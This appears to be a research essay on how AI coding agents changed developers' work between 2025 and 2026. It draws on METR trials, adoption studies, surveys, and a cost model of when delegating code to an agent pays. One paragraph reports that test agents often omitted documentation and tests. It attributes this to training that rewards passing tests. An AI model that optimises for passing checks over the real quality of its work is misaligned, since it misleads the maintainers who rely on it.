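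The screen recordings help explain the lost time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, checking output or doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour on a task with AI before discarding everything and doing it by hand. Every developer reported having to modify code they had accepted, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

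In a later version of the paper, METR examined 21 possible causes and found support for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, knew their projects very well, and worked on large, complicated code. The AI was unreliable and lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as why an odd line had to stay to support older software. METR warned that the sample was too small to test the causes separately.

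METR also ran agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the same projects without human help. In preliminary results, the agents often got the core of a change right but left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. One would expect this pattern from a model whose training rewards passing tests, because tests can check what code does more easily than whether a maintainer would accept it.

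### Objections to the trial

The slowdown surprised many people, and critics raised three main objections. One concerns the sample, which had only sixteen people. Developers who depended on AI also had a reason not to join, since they would have to give it up for half their tasks. METR found no sign during recruitment that such developers were staying away, but one participant said afterwards that they would probably not join another such study because they would have to work without AI.

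Another objection is that these developers knew their code too well to need help. The data weakly support this. The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers rated as familiar, and some developers said AI saved them a lot of time on unfamiliar ones. One, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves code) for the first time, thought the work would have taken three hours longer without AI. METR accepts that people starting new projects or working on unfamiliar code may have gained a lot. Maintainers with five years' experience of a project are not typical professionals, so the 19% figure should not be applied to the whole industry.

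The most disputed objection is that the participants did not know the tools. Almost all had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* reports that the programmer Simon Willison thought the trial mainly showed how steep the learning curve was, and that the only participant with more than 50 hours of earlier Cursor experience was 38% faster with AI. According to The Decoder (2025), another participant, Quentin Anthony, recommended starting new chats often and limiting the time spent on any exchange with a model.

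METR's own figures count against a simple version of this argument. People who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who had not, and nobody's results clearly improved over their first 30 to 50 hours. One fast developer could easily be an exception. The trial cannot rule out that the benefit requires hundreds of hours or different habits. It also ended only weeks after Codex and Claude 4 came out. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that later models do speed up developers.

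A tool can spread before it saves any time, partly because its users believe it already does. METR notes that many participants kept using Cursor after the trial and that some found working with AI less tiring.

### Companies that adopted Cursor's agent

Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, found a very different result by comparing organisations that already had Cursor when its agent became the default with organisations that did not use it. After the change, the first group merged 39% more pull requests relative to the second, according to *The productivity impact of coding agents*, a summary by Cursor's president, Schulz, published by the company. A merged pull request is one that the project has accepted, so this figure counts finished changes rather than all the code written.

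The average number of lines and files in each pull request did not change significantly, and neither did the share that developers later reversed. These results make it less likely that the number of pull requests rose only because developers made them smaller or wrote worse code.

Sarkar had data on tens of thousands of users, but the 39% comes from comparing only 24 organisations that had Cursor with 8 that didn't, according to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025). Nobody assigned the tool at random, and companies that adopt new tools early may also be growing or reorganising. Cursor also made the agent its default five days before Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, so the estimate probably combines the effects of the agent and a better model.

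The two studies can both be right. METR timed maintainers on fixed tasks in code they knew very well, while Sarkar counted the output of whole companies, where many people work on code that somebody else wrote. A developer who gets help with dull tasks may finish some that would otherwise have waited for months, which raises output without making any given task quicker. Together, the studies leave it uncertain whether the average effect of early agents was positive or negative.

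In Sarkar's data, more experienced developers accepted an agent's edits more often, while junior developers were more likely to accept autocomplete suggestions. One standard deviation more experience was associated with about a 6% higher acceptance rate for agents. Experienced developers were also more likely to ask for a plan before any code, and RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that people who planned first accepted more of the results. Working with an agent rewards experience because the developer has to describe a whole task and then decide whether the result is sound, instead of judging a line at a time as with autocomplete.

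### What the surveys of 2025 recorded

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* found that 51% of professional developers used AI tools daily by mid-2025. Only 15% used agents daily at work and another 9% weekly, while 37% neither used agents nor planned to. The question covered agents for any purpose, so the share using coding agents was probably a little lower.

The survey also asked which parts of their work people did with AI. Of the roughly 30,500 respondents who answered for writing code, about 6% already did it mostly with AI, 41% did it partly with AI, and the rest had not started, based on the survey's published counts. Asked whether AI had changed how they completed their work in the past year, 16% said to a great extent, 35% said somewhat, and 41% said hardly or not at all. Asked whether vibe coding was part of their professional work, about 15% gave some form of yes and 77% said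 no.

Distrust of AI tools grew along with their use. Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) reports that the share of developers who distrusted the accuracy of AI output rose from 31% to 46% in a year. The most common complaint, from 66%, was that answers were "almost right, but not quite". This fits METR's recordings of developers checking and repairing plausible code.

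A separate survey by DORA, Google's research programme on software teams, covered nearly 5,000 technology professionals (Salva, 2025, *How are developers using AI?*). The share using AI rose from 76% in 2024 to 90% in 2025, and more than 80% said it made them more productive (TechTarget, 2025). But 61% never used an agent mode, and chatbots were still the most common way to use AI (TechRepublic, *Google DORA Research*). The two surveys drew on different groups and asked different questions, yet both found that most developers used AI and that most did not use agents.

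### Editors and agents under the two tests

The shift to AI editors fails the strict test. Enough professionals used AI every day, but the test is about what they did first with an ordinary task, and in 2025 only about 6% wrote code mostly with AI. Use also grew slowly from year to year in both surveys, as it had since 2023, and neither survey shows a six-month period in which a third of professionals changed their default.

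The editor shift comes closer to passing the broad test. By early 2025, skilled users could describe a change and get usable edits across several files, which had never been practical by copying from a chat window. It is less certain that they could rely on this for real work. Karpathy's example was throwaway projects, and the developers in METR's study rejected more than half of Cursor's suggestions, although their code was unusually demanding. Under the broad test, it would be reasonable to count the shift as half an event and date it to the second half of 2024.

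The first agents fail the strict test more clearly. They were not the default, since 15% of professionals used agents daily in one survey and 61% of respondents never used them in the other. Both surveys took place before GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out, but people took up Codex at a steady rate after June, which does not suggest a sudden change by October.

The first agents pass the broad test. Demirer and colleagues matched people who adopted Claude Code with similarly active GitHub users from a year earlier. Between 11 and 20 weeks after adoption, the Claude Code users' commits had risen by about 140% relative to the comparison group. The same method gave 40% for the autocomplete tools of 2022. The true effect is probably smaller, because keen developers choose to adopt such tools, often when they are about to be busy. Developers who adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI, also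 had a lasting rise of 23%. Commits also overstate finished work. After 21 to 30 weeks, Claude Code users' releases of new software versions had risen by only 29%. But the increase in commits lasted for months, after the novelty should have worn off, which suggests that these developers had found a use for agents in real projects.

Claude Code, Cursor's agent and Codex gave developers essentially the same new ability, so they count as one event. The first previews came out in February 2025, but May is the better date for the event because Claude Code opened to everyone that month and its use began to grow quickly.

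## November 2025 to January 2026: developers hand over the writing of code

In mid-2025 most professional developers still wrote most of their code themselves. By January 2026 several well-known programmers said they had almost stopped writing code themselves. They usually credited Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025, and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on 11 December. People call this episode a step change more often than any other since 2023.

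Little in the launch figures stood out. Opus 4.5 was the fourth notable release in 12 days, after GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI made for its Codex harness. Willison noted at the time that Codex-Max had taken the lead on SWE-bench Verified with 77.9%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven weeks earlier, at 77.2%. The gap was three or four of the benchmark's 500 problems.

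Opus 4.5 was also behind the leader on the ECI, scoring 150.0 against the 153.1 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached six days earlier. GPT-5 had already scored 150.0 in August. Opus 4.5 gained about 3 points over Sonnet 4.5, less than half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain over its predecessor. By Epoch AI's original rule of thumb, a 3-point gain corresponds to a time horizon about 50% longer.

### What programmers reported

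Andrej Karpathy gave the most precise account of the change. In October 2025 he said of AI agents that "they just don't work", according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. In November he still did about 80% of his coding by hand and with autocomplete, and left 20% to agents. In December agents did 80%, and he did the rest as edits and touch-ups. *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding* quotes him: "I really am mostly programming in English now." In a February post that Willison (2026) reproduced, he wrote that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since", though with "a number of asterisks". He attributed the change to the models' higher quality and their ability to keep going through long tasks.

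Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, wrote on 27 December, in a post quoted by Willison, that he had landed 259 pull requests in 30 days and that Claude Code with Opus 4.5 had written every line. Together they added 40,000 lines and removed 38,000, so much of the work probably replaced existing code. A month later he said that Claude Code wrote "pretty much 100%" of his team's code, and that it had done so for him for more than two months. He must have switched by the week Opus 4.5 came out, if not before. Cherny was describing his own product, and his figures do not show how good the changes were or how many he would have made with an older model.

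Programmers outside the AI companies told similar stories. Adam Tornhill, a programmer for almost four decades, wrote that he had written his last lines of code by hand sometime in late 2025 without realising it. Martin Fowler, a writer on software design, quotes him in *November Inflection* (2026) and calls Opus 4.5 inside Claude Code a key moment. Fowler also dates GPT-5.2 to November, but Epoch AI dates it to 11 December. Paul Ford, who used to run a software consultancy, wrote in the New York Times that Claude Code "suddenly got much better" in November. He used it to rebuild his website, which he would have paid $25,000 for, and to clean up a friend's dataset, which he would once have charged $350,000 to do.

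Accounts from former sceptics, such as Karpathy and the programmer Max Woolf, are stronger evidence than accounts from enthusiasts. Woolf began with scripts that collected data about YouTube videos and worked up to rebuilding scikit-learn, a large machine-learning library, in Rust. He said that he kept trying to break the models with tasks that would have taken him months, and that the models kept getting them right. He called Opus 4.5 and its successors "an order of magnitude better" than models released months earlier. But he published this in late February, when he was already using newer models, so his account is weaker evidence about November.

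Willison thought a small improvement had carried the models across "an invisible capability line", after which they could solve many harder problems. As an example, he used Codex and GPT-5.2 to convert JustHTML, a Python library for reading web pages, to JavaScript in four and a half hours. He told LeadDev in *Why GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 are a leap forward for coding* (2026) that agents could now use tools for hours without getting worse, and could deliver what a developer wanted if the specification was good enough. They still made mistakes, but usually fixed them when asked.

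### Doubts about the jump

These accounts differ on when the change happened. Ford noticed it in November and Karpathy in December. Peter Steinberger, who created the document software PSPDFKit, credited GPT-5.2 and called the step up from GPT-5.1 "massive". Willison wrote about Opus 4.5 on the day it came out, in a post titled "Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult", but did not call it an inflection point until six weeks later.

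In Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different*, Nathan Lambert agreed with the enthusiasts that Claude Code had improved greatly, but he found it odd that the improvement seemed to come weeks after Anthropic added Opus 4.5. He suspected that a small change to the product had produced a large gain, real or perceived. If so, some of the credit belongs to the harness, the software around the model. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told LeadDev that people had also learned to use the models better.

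Other developers noticed no improvement. One, who was trying to build a note-taking app from scratch, could not relate to the enthusiasm. He had tried writing a detailed specification and a step-by-step plan with Opus 4.5 and telling it to write tests first. He had also tried giving it a short description and letting it take the lead. Either way, he had to find the bugs himself and guide it through each feature, and he saw basically no change since August. He suspected that the enthusiasts all worked on a narrow range of tasks, and that everyone else kept quiet because they blamed their own lack of skill.

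Another developer replied that Opus 4.5 had made it worthwhile to use agents for 80% to 90% of his changes to a million-line codebase. Opus 4.5 had converted about 2,000 lines of tests from one framework to another with little guidance. Sonnet 4.5 had taken three times as long to do the same job and left more bugs. He still watched Opus 4.5 closely and designed the systems himself.

In this exchange, the developer with the new project was disappointed and the one with the huge old codebase was satisfied, which runs against a common assumption. Lambert thought the models were much easier to use on new code than on production codebases, and *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding* suggests that Karpathy's experience may apply mainly to new or personal projects. The precision of the task may explain the difference better than the age of the code. Converting tests, like converting JustHTML or scikit-learn,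 starts from working code that defines almost everything the result should do, while a description of a new app leaves most of that undecided. Two anecdotes are too few to confirm this explanation, but they do show that agents worked for some tasks and not for others.

Fowler and Willison both pointed out that many programmers first had time to try the new models over the Christmas break. Some of what felt like a sudden improvement may also have been people catching up with several months of progress at once. This could explain a burst of enthusiasm in January, but not why people kept using agents after they returned to work, so the important evidence comes from the months that followed.

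### Traces in public code

In public repositories, the adoption of coding agents clearly accelerated at the start of 2026 rather than in November. *Agentic Much?* dates each project's adoption by the first trace of an agent, such as an instruction file or a commit signed by the agent. Adoption was fastest from mid-May 2025, slowed between September and December, and then picked up sharply. The researchers consider this consistent with the better models of late 2025, such as Opus 4.5.

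Adoption of Claude Code, Cursor and Codex sped up at the turn of the year, while adoption of GitHub Copilot rose at a steadier rate. A flaw in how the researchers dated projects would probably have made adoption of all four appear to speed up.

*Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the count in early April. In about six weeks, the low estimate of adoption in the original set of projects had risen from 22% to 26%, and the high estimate from 29% to 33%. But a project counts as an adopter if it has even one trace of agent use. In the February data, agents had signed most of the commits in only about 5% of the projects where they had signed any.

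Agents did far more of the work in projects that began after August 2025 than in older ones. At least 72% of the new projects had traces of agents. Among projects that contained agent files, agents had signed more than a fifth of the commits in 42% of the new projects and 20% of the older ones. Agents probably wrote more commits than they signed, because developers can switch the signatures off. Commits that appeared to be human added a median of 29 lines in new projects and 10 in older ones, which Robbes and colleagues think is most likely because of unsigned agent work. However, they only included projects with at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. Few projects reach that size within a few months, and those that do may be the ones built with agents.

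Khosravani and Mockus found that, after excluding conventional bots, agents signed 1.6% of commits in December 2025 and 6.7% in March 2026. These percentages cover only projects where an agent signed at least one commit between December and April. *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026) put Claude Code's share of all public GitHub commits at 4% in early February. Even allowing for agent-written commits that weren't signed, Karpathy and Cherny were clearly relying on agents far more than most people who publish code.

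### Agents overtake autocomplete in Cursor

Cursor's own records show developers shifting from autocomplete to agents within a single product. Truell reports in *The third era of AI software development* that in March 2025, Cursor had about 2.5 times as many users of Tab, its autocomplete feature, as users of agents. By February 2026, it had twice as many agent users as Tab users. If every customer used only one of the two, agent users would have risen from 29% of the total to 67%.

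Truell, one of Cursor's founders, says that habits changed slowly through the summer and then rapidly "over the last few months". He credits the faster change to Claude Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3 and Cursor's own Composer 1.5, all released after Opus 4.5. He gives figures for only two points in time, so we can't tell from them whether agents overtook autocomplete in October, December or February. Cursor was launching a new agent product that week and had an interest in presenting agents as the future. Still, its customers had both tools in the same window and increasingly chose the agent.

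### What surveys recorded

Surveys can show how far the change reached beyond public code and Cursor's customers. In January 2026 the toolmaker JetBrains surveyed more than 10,000 professional developers, mostly through Instagram advertisements that did not mention AI, and weighted the answers to represent developers worldwide. JetBrains Research's *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026) reports that 90% regularly used some AI tool at work. The most common were GitHub Copilot, at 29%, and the ordinary ChatGPT chatbot, at 28%. Only 3% used Codex. JetBrains also asked about Claude Code in four successive surveys:

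| When JetBrains asked | Developers using Claude Code at work |
|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | about 3% |
| September 2025 | about 12% |
| January 2026 | 18% |
| May–July 2026 | 39% |

Claude Code gained roughly two percentage points a month in the summer of 2025, one and a half in the autumn and four in the first half of 2026. This matches the slowdown and later acceleration in *Agentic Much?*, which measures projects rather than people. The January survey, taken at the height of the excitement, therefore showed no unusual growth up to that point, and the wider change came afterwards.

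Readers of software newsletters adopted AI tools earlier. The Pragmatic Engineer's *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Code was already the most-used tool among more than 900 subscribers who answered in January and February. About 56% said they did at least 70% of their engineering work with AI. The respondents were volunteers interested in the subject, and working "with AI" includes asking a chatbot for advice.

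The most direct evidence about who writes the code comes from JetBrains Research's *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professionals in May to July 2026. On average, respondents said that agents had written 47% of their work code in the previous month entirely, that they had written 38% with some help from AI, and that they had written 27% alone. These shares add up to 112% because respondents chose ranges such as 21–40%, and JetBrains used the midpoints. Scaling the total to 100% would put the agents' share at about 42%.

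Developers varied widely around these averages. About 22% said agents wrote more than 80% of their code. When JetBrains Research grouped developers with similar answers, 31% fell into a group in which agents wrote an average of 84% of the code. Another 47% mixed agents with AI-assisted writing, and 23% still wrote most of their code by hand.

Other surveys gave similar results. In *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026), 7,258 web developers said that AI generated 56% of their code, up from 28% a year earlier. In the JetBrains survey, developers who mainly used JavaScript or TypeScript, the usual languages of the web, put the agents' share at 54% to 55%. In May 2026, Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) found that 59% of respondents used agents, almost double the figure in its 2025 survey, though mostly one agent at a time and under supervision.

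Developers who worked close to the hardware adopted AI most slowly. C and C++ programmers still wrote 38% of their code without any AI. The Pragmatic Engineer reported on an engineer at a conference in early 2026 who programmed embedded devices in C and assembly language and still wrote more code by hand than with agents. Adoption also varied by region. In China, Japan and South Korea, 32% to 35% of developers had agents write more than 80% of their code, about twice the share in Europe.

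### Whether developers produced more

Microsoft's internal records provide the best estimate of how the new agents affected output. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied the company's engineers from January to April 2026, focusing on those who used Claude Code or Copilot CLI, GitHub's terminal agent, in the week of 5 January. They used the previous 461 days to work out how these engineers' merged pull requests usually rose and fell with those of colleagues who never used either tool. They then used that pattern and the colleagues' later output to estimate how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without the agents.

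The adopters merged 24% more than that estimate (95% interval, 14.5% to 33.7%). The researchers found no effect when they repeated the calculation with a false starting date in October, which makes it less likely that the adopters were already pulling ahead. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite an earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects, which found that the gain disappeared by the third month. Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot in their editors, so the 24% is in addition to any gain from older AI tools.

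However, the adopters chose for themselves to use the agents, and merged pull requests are an imperfect measure of useful work. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells AI tools. Microsoft's wider use of these agents rose sharply from around 5 January, which fits the public data, but the company was also giving more people access at the time. The study is therefore evidence of a lasting rise in output, but it doesn't show that Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 caused it. The 24% gain is also much smaller than the one Willison described to LeadDev, when he said he could produce ten times as much software as before.

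METR's second randomised trial was better suited to measuring speed, but the developers' new habits undermined it. The trial began in August 2025 with 10 of the 16 developers from the early-2025 trial and 47 new ones. In its February 2026 update, METR reports these changes in the time a task took when AI was allowed:

| Group | Change in time | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
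| The 10 who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Much of the change from +19% to −18% could be due to chance, because the two intervals overlap. The later estimates also combine all the tasks since August, so they cannot show whether a sudden change occurred in late November.

The experiment probably missed part of AI's benefit because developers refused to work without AI and held back some tasks. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, with AI halving the time for five and making no difference to the others. AI would save 25 of the 100 hours, or 25%. If the developer withheld three of the tasks that AI speeds up, it would save only 10 of the remaining 70 hours, or 14%, so an experiment that measured those seven tasks correctly would still understate the benefit across all ten.

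Some bias also arose after the random assignment. Developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest ones, the average time without AI would look too short. Some developers also said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, so tasks that took the same time were not always done equally well.

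METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much the effect of AI had improved since early 2025, so *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) criticises posts that presented the update as proof of an 18% productivity gain. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) analysed the same data separately and found a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large benefit, and about 25% for the developer who gained most. Some experienced programmers refused to go back to writing half their code without AI, even for $50 an hour, which is also evidence about how developers work.

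### The turn of the year under the two tests

By the end of January 2026, the episode had not passed the strict test for a step change in practice. 18% of developers were using Claude Code and 3% were using Codex, and many of them must have used agents for only part of their work. The programmers who announced in January that everything had changed were describing their own work and that of their peers.

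But the test allows about six months, and the result had changed by the middle of the year. By April, more than a third of Stack Overflow's respondents used agents daily at work. Between May and July, agents wrote most of the code for the 31% in JetBrains's leading group and for some in its middle group. That is close enough to a third to count as many professionals. Surveys, public repositories and Microsoft's internal records all show use rising quickly from January, so more than one independent kind of evidence supports the shift and its timing, although only the surveys show how many professionals had changed their default.

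The six-month limit is the hardest part of the strict test to establish. No survey asked the same people, or even the same question, about agent-written code in November and again in May. Some of the 31% had surely changed their default during 2025. But Stack Overflow's mid-2025 survey found that only about 6% of respondents wrote code mostly with AI, and the JetBrains surveys and repository data show slower growth that autumn than in the following spring. Most of the shift probably happened between December 2025 and June 2026. The episode narrowly passes the strict test, the first to do so since March 2023.

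This change passes the broad test more easily, and December 2025 is the best date for it. By then, skilled users such as Karpathy and Tornhill relied on agents for nearly all their code. It is less clear that this was a new way of working, because the first agents had already passed the broad test in May 2025. The argument for counting it separately is that in May developers gave agents selected tasks and still wrote code themselves, whereas by December some had stopped writing code. Someone who considers this a more reliable version of the same practice would count one event in 2025 instead of two.

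## Why a small gain in a model can change practice suddenly

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 scored only modestly higher on tests than earlier models, yet some programmers changed how they worked within weeks of the releases. A common explanation is that the models crossed a reliability threshold. Willison writes in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* that coding agents went "from often-work to mostly-work", so developers no longer spent most of their time fixing the agents' mistakes. Simple arithmetic shows how a gain of ten percentage points can reverse a developer's choice.

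### When delegating pays

Suppose a developer can do a task by hand in time T. Delegating it to an agent costs time c, for writing the instructions and reviewing the result. The agent succeeds with probability p, and if it fails, the developer discards its work and does the task by hand. While the agent runs, the developer does something else. The average time with the agent is then

c + (1 − p)T

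This is less than T when pT is greater than c, so delegating pays when

p > c/T

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), which compares models with human experts on real work tasks, uses essentially the same calculation to estimate how much time a model saves. One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower* applies it to an average GDPval task, which takes an expert seven hours to do and one hour to check. If the model succeeds 72% of the time, the calculation gives a saving of about four hours, minus the time spent writing the prompt. One Useful Thing puts the saving at three hours.

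A programming example uses a one-hour task and three models, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% time horizons METR estimates at roughly 2.3, 4.8 and 12 hours. METR's horizon formula converts these horizons into success rates, given a slope b. The example assumes that all three models share a slope of 0.41, roughly the value implied by METR's figures for Opus 4.6. If briefing and review take 40 minutes, the threshold is 40/60, or 67%.

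| 50% horizon | Success on a one-hour task | Average time with the agent | Faster choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 hours | 62% | 63 min | By hand |
| 4.8 hours | 72% | 57 min | Agent |
| 12 hours | 81% | 51 min | Agent |

The success rate rises by about ten points from each model to the next, but the choice changes only between the first and second models. A developer whose work consisted of such tasks would go from delegating none of them to delegating all of them.

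The time saved changes much less, from zero at the threshold to three minutes per hour with the second model. If the threshold account is right, habits change suddenly but speed at first improves only slightly. This small gain is closer to the 6% speed-up that TFD found in METR's trial data than to the tenfold gains some programmers described.

This example can't be used to date the real change. The 40 minutes is invented, and the three horizons used here may not be on the same scale, because METR revised many of its horizons in January 2026. The result also depends on the slope. METR found that a single slope for all models best predicted results on unseen tasks, and that slope is steeper than 0.41. With a slope of 0.6, the first model would succeed 67% of the time, and the two options would already be about equally good.

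### What moves the threshold

Small differences in review time have a large effect on when a developer should switch. For the same one-hour task and a slope of 0.41:

| Briefing and review | Success rate needed | 50% horizon needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 min | 33% | 19 min |
| 30 min | 50% | 1 hour |
| 40 min | 67% | 3.2 hours |
| 50 min | 83% | 15 hours |

Someone who needs 30 minutes could have switched from working by hand around the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. Someone who needs 50 minutes should still work by hand, even with Opus 4.6 available. If horizons double every seven months, as Kwa and colleagues first estimated, the top and bottom rows of the table are more than three years apart. Two competent developers can therefore disagree about the same model and both be right if, for example, one is converting a test suite and the other is building a new app, which takes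 much longer to check.

The codebase matters because METR bases its task lengths on how long the work takes people who are new to the code. Suppose an issue takes a contractor an hour and the project's maintainer ten minutes. An agent with a 72% success rate saves the contractor an average of 43 minutes and the maintainer only 7, before subtracting the time spent briefing the agent and reviewing its work. Seven minutes is hardly enough for the maintainer to explain the issue and read the result. This helps explain the slowdown in METR's early-2025 trial.

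For longer tasks, the threshold depends on whether briefing and review take longer too. If a four-hour task still needed only 40 minutes of briefing and review, the threshold would be 17%, and even the first model, at 42%, would be worth using. If they still took two-thirds of the four hours, the threshold would stay at 67%, and the model with a 12-hour horizon would just miss it.

The formula also assumes that failed work is worthless. If a developer could use a failed attempt to halve the remaining work, the threshold in the main example would fall from 67% to 33%. On the other hand, the formula assumes that review catches every failure. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the example of a tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks. The tool saves time overall only if each defect takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later. People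 who trust a model too much check less and so appear to work faster, which means some of the apparent gain in early 2026 may have been postponed work.

### A constant rate of failure

The success rates above come from one choice of curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler one, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. The success rate is then

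P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the task's length and h the 50% horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent that completes a one-hour task half the time completes a two-hour task a quarter of the time and a four-hour task one time in sixteen.

Ord reasons that a long task is a series of smaller ones, and that failing any of them fails the whole task. This explains why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of getting through one day, it has only a 25% chance of getting through two. Ord's model also implies that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. Its curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, although Ord judged this from charts and had not run a formal test.

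In February 2026 Ord withdrew the claim that the rate is constant. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

A k of 1 gives the constant rate, and a k below 1 means that failure becomes less likely as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. For the one-hour task, the three curves give:

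| 50% horizon | METR's curve, b = 0.41 | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 hours | 62% | 74% | 66% |
| 4.8 hours | 72% | 87% | 76% |
| 12 hours | 81% | 94% | 86% |

If the failure rate is constant, all three models pass the 67% threshold, and the switch would have come at a horizon of 1.7 hours. With the other two curves, the switch still falls between the first model and the second.

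The curves differ much more at near-perfect reliability, which a developer would want before accepting code without review. The 99% horizon is a twentieth as long on Hamilton's curve as on METR's, and there isn't enough data to tell which is right. The threshold account can therefore help estimate when developers start delegating, but it is of very little help in estimating when they could safely stop checking.

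### From one developer to many

Developers differ widely in how good a model must be before they change how they work. As models steadily improve, developers should therefore switch one after another, so adoption would be gradual even if each person switched suddenly. Practice as a whole changes suddenly only if something causes many developers to switch at about the same time.

One possible reason is that developers can delegate several steps at once. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that can let AI carry out a chain of steps and check only the final result. Suppose a job has two steps that each take 30 minutes by hand, and a check takes 20 minutes whether AI did one step or both. Delegating a single step saves time on average only if AI succeeds in more than 67% of attempts. Delegating both saves time if AI gets the whole job right in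 more than a third of attempts, which requires a success rate of about 58% on each step if the steps succeed independently. When the success rate on each step rises past 58%, the fastest plan switches from doing the whole job by hand to delegating all of it.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues found in their data that the steps people gave to AI were next to each other more often than would be expected by chance. This supports the idea of chains, but it does not show that anyone switched suddenly.

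*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) gives a more general cause for the jump. For a given amount of checking, a worker's payoff rises or falls in proportion to the share of work delegated, so the best choice is to delegate either all of it or none. A slight difference in checking skill can lead one worker to delegate everything and an otherwise similar worker to delegate nothing. Lijo found similar behaviour in an experiment with an AI model that reviewed AI-written briefs. As the stated error rate rose, the model switched from checking nothing to checking everything, close to the point where checking became worthwhile. However, Lijo gave the model explicit costs, and people rarely know theirs.

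All three arguments concern a single worker or firm. They explain why each switch is more sudden and larger, but not why so many happened in the same winter.

### Harnesses and prices

A developer can also cross the threshold without a better model, because a better harness can raise p or reduce c. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the improvement in real work came from harnesses. METR (2026) tested part of this claim and found that neither Opus 4.5 in Claude Code nor GPT-5 in Codex had a longer time horizon than in METR's own harnesses. One of METR's harnesses was just a loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again.

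METR's result makes it unlikely that these harnesses greatly raised the success rate on well-defined tasks. But no developer reviews the work in METR's tests, so they don't measure whether a harness reduces c. If clearer summaries of an agent's changes cut briefing and review from 40 minutes to 35, the threshold would fall from 67% to 58%, and the first model in the example would pass it. Comparisons between harnesses also depend on the starting point, as Gundlach, Brown and colleagues acknowledge about their own results.

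To separate the effects of the model and the harness, researchers could randomly assign developers an old or new model in an old or new harness, and record both success and review time. The public record allows a rougher check. Adoption sped up for Claude Code, Cursor and Codex at the turn of the year, so a change to any one of them cannot fully explain the shift.

Prices also fell, which can decide whether a model that saves little time is worth using. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, reports that Opus 4.5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, much less than the previous Opus. At those prices, a session with a million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens would cost $7.50. That equals four and a half minutes of a developer's time at $100 an hour, more than the three minutes the second model saves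 in the example.

If price were the main cause, developers who paid by the token would have changed their habits, and those on flat subscriptions or an employer's account would not have. Anthropic's price cut also cannot explain why people who credited GPT-5.2 changed theirs.

### Time to experiment, and imitation

The change may also have been in developers' estimate of p rather than in p itself. Many tried the new agents over the Christmas break. If that free time was the main cause of the switch, developers who worked through the holiday should have switched later than those who had it off.

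Developers take time to learn to use a better model, even without a holiday. Cursor and the economist Suproteem Sarkar studied developers at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026 and found that weekly messages per user rose by 44%. In *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, Melas-Kyriazi writes that developers first used better models to do more work of the same difficulty, then turned to more complex work four to six weeks later. This delay could explain why Interconnects noticed a jump only weeks after Opus 4.5 came out, even if there was no hidden change to Claude Code.

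However, four to six weeks after 24 November falls between 22 December and 5 January, so the delay is hard to separate from the holiday. Most of the growth in complex requests came in the last six weeks of the study, which fits slow learning better than the holiday, but newer models were also out by then.

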